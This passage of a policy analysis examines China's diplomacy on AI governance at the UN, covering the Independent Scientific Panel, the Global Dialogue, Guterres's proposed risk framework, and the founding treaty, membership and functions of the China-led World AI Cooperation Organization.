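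Many developing countries share China's concerns. At the launch, the G77 asked for capacity-building, affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. In the Security Council, Pakistan's defence minister wanted AI governance anchored in the UN and warned against "technological monopoly". Somalia's president spoke of a "risk of digital colonialism" (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, 2025). These governments have reasons independent of China's for wanting a say in AI governance.

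But they do not share all of Ma's position. In its launch statement, the bloc did not complain about hegemony or the overuse of national security. Some developing countries also went further on safety and rights than Ma did at the launch. The bloc asked for AI that is "trustworthy, interpretable, ethical", and Somalia's president wanted global standards that respect human rights.

A 2026 University of Lodz policy brief on China's language at the UN in 2024 and 2025 offers another explanation. It describes a deliberate "normative ambiguity" in which China uses broad principles that suit many political systems, limit outside scrutiny and leave it free to set its own domestic policy. It is difficult to establish whether the vagueness is deliberate, since most UN speeches are vague. But the description fits Ma's five principles, none of which would require China to change a domestic rule.

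### The vote on the Panel

The consensus broke down in February 2026, when Guterres presented his list of 40 experts. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to the Russian expert. The vote showed how isolated Washington was, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so other governments were not necessarily all enthusiastic.

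China's representative asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The EU and its partners asked for scientific excellence and independence, and Britain wanted the Panel to publish its working procedures.

Two of the Panel's 40 members are from China, the most that the resolution allows. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists them as Jian Wang and Haitao Song. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and directs the research institute ZJ Lab, and Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to Fudan University.

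### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The Panel presented its first report on 6 July 2026, as the first full session of the Dialogue opened in Geneva. It warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) summarizes the Panel's findings that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. The Panel also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

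China got part of what it asked for. The report treats the AI divide as a matter of who can influence the technology's development as well as who can use it, which is close to Ma's argument about equality. But capacity-building is one subject among many in the report, which covers seven areas, including security and human rights. The Panel plans its next briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work. The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence.

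The Geneva meeting drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on AI divides. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026) reports that he again called the UN the main channel and asked for a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". The term more often refers to a state's control over its own data and infrastructure. Jia's definition suits China, which wants other countries to adopt its models while Washington promotes American ones.

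His emphasis on capacity-building was in line with that of other governments. Organizers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is the best evidence that China's priority is common among governments. Governments may still consider safety important, since a country without computing power or trained regulators may reasonably want those first. But the ranking suggests that a Dialogue run by governments alone, as the Group of 77 and China had wanted for one of its two tracks, would have paid less attention to safety.

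### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

By the autumn of 2026, Chinese officials were speaking more openly about AI safety. On 15 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI down. Guo said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He did not endorse a slowdown, and he repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. Two weeks later, a reporter asked whether a new AI dialogue with Washington marked a change of policy, and Guo again said the UN should be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

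Guterres then proposed something much closer to the global framework that Ma had described. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). At the Security Council the next day, he called for common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks, and said countries must use the Dialogue and the Panel to build cooperation (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

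In the same debate, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for responsible use of AI, criticized technological barriers and the overstretching of national security, and described the UN as the main channel for governing technology. People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) does not mention Guterres's framework or his deadline in its account of the speech, and no clear Chinese answer to either has emerged.

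The proposal is awkward for China. Its diplomats say they want a UN framework open to all countries, but independent oversight could mean outsiders examining Chinese models, and Chinese officials usually put sovereignty first. The timetable is difficult for everyone. Guterres's year ends in November 2027, soon after the start of the Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact. Before then, the only consultations among governments that the resolution provides for are on "common understandings", a phrase negotiators chose in 2025 after failing to agree on anything stronger.

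## How does the World AI Cooperation Organization fit with the UN?

China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, but it is also building an AI organisation outside the UN. These positions can be consistent, since states run many treaty bodies outside the UN system. The foreign ministry's concept paper ruled out only a new framework outside the existing system. A small training agency in Shanghai would hardly break that promise, but a body that wrote AI rules for a fifth of the world's governments might.

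### A proposal without a charter

China had put little about WAICO in writing when Li proposed it on 26 July 2025. The government provisionally planned to put the headquarters in Shanghai, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). CGTN reported that officials later described the proposal as a response to developing countries that wanted help closing the AI divide. Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The charter was not public, so outsiders could not tell who would vote, who would pay or whether the guidelines would be binding. No country formally announced that it would join until July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries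 sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

The Shanghai conference issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day as Li's proposal. Point 11 of the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes the UN the main channel and backs the "early operation" of the Panel and the Dialogue, which the General Assembly created a month later. For technical standards, the plan relies on national standards bodies and three established organisations, one of which, the International Telecommunication Union, is a UN agency. It also calls for a system to test AI, the sharing of information about threats, and emergency response, but does not assign these tasks to any institution.

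None of the plan's 13 points mentions WAICO, so someone who read only the plan that day would have concluded that the existing bodies were enough.

### Ma's answer in September

At the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, Ma said he looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the Dialogue as both worked to spread the benefits of AI and close the AI divide. He did not explain what either would do for the other.

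The documents support a rough division of labour in which the Panel assesses evidence, governments and others talk in the Dialogue, and WAICO trains people and brings technology to countries that lack it. The resolution on the two UN bodies set aside no money for capacity-building, so WAICO could help with that.

WAICO and the UN overlap most on rules and standards, where the two could end up with competing rules. Right after backing the UN as the main channel, Ma offered to work with all sides on "alignment and coordination on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". The founding agreement gives WAICO this task in almost the same words. Interoperability is also both on the Dialogue's agenda and among WAICO's functions.

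### From New York to the signing ceremony

Li mentioned WAICO once in the general debate. Five weeks later, on 1 November 2025, Xi promoted it himself at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit, which left Xi without competition from a US leader. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the project sped up after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity-building at UN headquarters, so China was using the UN to gather support for a body outside it.

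Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day, Xi presented WAICO to the World AI Conference as China's response to developing countries' demands and a way to bring states together on AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

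### What the agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes: to develop AI for people and make it available to all, to widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to bridge the AI divide, and to address risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy AI. Like the two UN bodies, it covers only civilian AI. Its functions include training, support for open-source software, and a platform that matches countries' needs with what other members can supply.

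The main institutional rules are these:

- Organs: a Council of member states takes the decisions and elects a chairperson. A Secretariat carries the decisions out.
- Voting: two-thirds of the members must be present. The Council seeks consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.
- Membership: any state may apply, and the Council approves applications.
- Money: members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided that it does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO can earn revenue from projects as well.
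- Entry into force: three states must ratify.
- Withdrawal: a member must give at least a year's notice.

Magliveras reports no veto or extra votes for China. China's influence would come from hosting the organisation, paying for it and supplying much of the technology. The funding clause deserves some suspicion because a Chinese AI company could help pay for a body that introduces its products to foreign governments. The Council would have to approve the money, but many of its members would also hope for cheap access to those products.

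The low threshold for ratification lets WAICO start quickly, though possibly with very few members. If it had only three, two could hold a valid meeting and make decisions. Magliveras warns that the organisation's future would be in doubt if membership failed to grow well beyond three.

One of WAICO's functions is to promote global AI governance and "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". The clause doesn't specify whether WAICO or the UN would adjust to the other. Members could bring their own rules into line with what the UN agrees, or they could agree on a position in Shanghai and take it to the UN. Magliveras describes no requirement that WAICO report to the General Assembly.

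Magliveras suggests that if WAICO produced binding rules, the UN could hardly leave it out of the Dialogue or out of any legal instrument that the Panel drafted. The Panel is unlikely to draft such an instrument, because it is not even allowed to recommend policy. Including WAICO in the Dialogue is more realistic, although the Dialogue would have no power to adopt WAICO's rules.

### Who has joined, and is WAICO in force?

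Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). This brought the total to 37. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists them all in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (where SESEC places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are among the larger members.

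China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that day that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, which its legislature had decided to do on 6 November. Guo named no other country that had ratified, and two more ratifications are needed before the agreement takes effect. WAICO therefore had founding members, a seat and an agreement, but was not yet legally in operation. The state newspaper *Economic Daily* (2026) praised China for acting in under four months, on the grounds that AI governance could not wait.

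The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU country are missing from the list of 37. The United States rejects global AI governance altogether, so nobody expected it to join. The EU has its own binding AI Act, which is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO's approach, according to a commentary published by Ludovika, a Hungarian university. No strongly Western-aligned country has joined or is likely to, according to the Indian magazine India's World. India's absence is harder to explain by Western alignment, since it belongs to both BRICS and the Group of 77. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister attended the Shanghai conference.

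Countries can join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. According to Tanner and colleagues, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. At the Shanghai conference, Kazakhstan's president offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia. Kazakhstan is seeking benefits from both sides, which is sensible for a country in its position.

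### WAICO beside the two UN bodies

| | WAICO | The Dialogue | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 38 founding states; open to all states | All 193 UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Legal basis | A treaty, not in force until three states ratify | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | The same resolution |
| Host | China, with a permanent seat in Shanghai | The UN, in Geneva and New York by turns | The UN |
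| Tasks | Training, supply of technology, coordination of rules and standards | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary | A yearly report on the evidence |
| Safety | One of four purposes | One of four themes, together with interoperability | Assesses risks and safeguards without recommending policy |

The Dialogue has a broader membership than WAICO, but WAICO is more likely to last. Participants in an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, due in New York in May 2027. WAICO has no end date. If governments let the Dialogue lapse, WAICO could outlast the UN forum it is meant to supplement.

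All three address safety, but the UN bodies have done more on it so far. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* reports that two of the Dialogue's four themes dealt with safety, rights and human oversight. Safety is one of WAICO's purposes, but according to Magliveras it has no power to test models or inspect companies. A post by legal scholars on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog had used China's 2025 proposal as the starting point for a far stronger treaty body, which would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

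China did raise safety in some detail at the Shanghai conference. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) asks leading AI companies to develop frontier models prudently and guard against systemic risks. It also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and worldwide mechanisms for managing crises. But its paragraph on WAICO is about helping the Global South to develop, apply and govern AI, and assigns none of this safety work to the new organisation. On global governance, the statement supports the UN's "central role" and warns of fragmentation, which is slightly awkward because WAICO was founded the same week.

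### What did Guterres endorse?

Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, he called Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative a strong message of Chinese commitment and WAICO "its natural development". China could fairly take this as approval, but the remark about WAICO was only half a sentence, and Guterres spent much more of his speech on the UN's own projects.

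Xinhua quoted the phrase, followed by Guterres's remark that "every nation needs a seat at the table". It left out his next sentence, in which he said that the table "is now being built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". Without that sentence, a reader could easily think he meant a seat at WAICO.

Guterres also said that a third of humanity is offline and that developing countries get "just a trickle" of private investment in AI. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, which was still in preparation. There was no Global Fund for AI yet, but Guterres said he would "soon" make recommendations for one.

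### A rival structure or a development body?

Several analysts see WAICO as the start of an alternative to existing institutions. Before the signing, Basu argued in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that Beijing's AI diplomacy was turning from infrastructure and technical standards to remaking global norms and institutions. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes the case most fully in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from CEIAS, a Slovak-based institute on Asia. He argues that WAICO doesn't have to replace the UN to have influence, because an organisation that trains officials, convenes governments and sets standards gradually shapes what counts as good practice, and its members can then promote these ideas in more influential forums.

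Caster adds that China prefers the parts of the UN system that governments control to those in which companies and civil society have a say. The agreement fits this preference, since SESEC reports that the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers and mentions no such status for anyone else. The Group of 77 and China had likewise wanted governments in charge of the UN's scientific panel.

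Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks reading WAICO mainly as a rule-making body "might be the wrong starting point". In CEIAS's collection, she describes it as a container for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and finds its vagueness typical of Chinese initiatives. She thinks norms may still spread, but more along with Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarise were harsher, calling WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also wrongly thought it had few African participants; ten of the first 29 signatories are African.

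Blablová's account fits the evidence better for now. WAICO has issued no standards, and its members publicly ask for practical help. Cambodia's prime minister, for example, told the conference that developing countries needed wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. But the suspicion that WAICO will make rules is not only a Western one. The RCC, a telecommunications body to which six of the founders belong, lists the harmonisation of technical standards first among WAICO's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), and does not list training.

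Blablová also expects WAICO to give China a standing constituency for its positions at the UN. China already has one in the Group of 77, which is more than three times as large, so WAICO would add few votes. It could help more with organisation, because it would have a permanent staff in Shanghai working on AI all year, while the Group of 77 negotiates mainly on economic and development questions, of which AI is only one.
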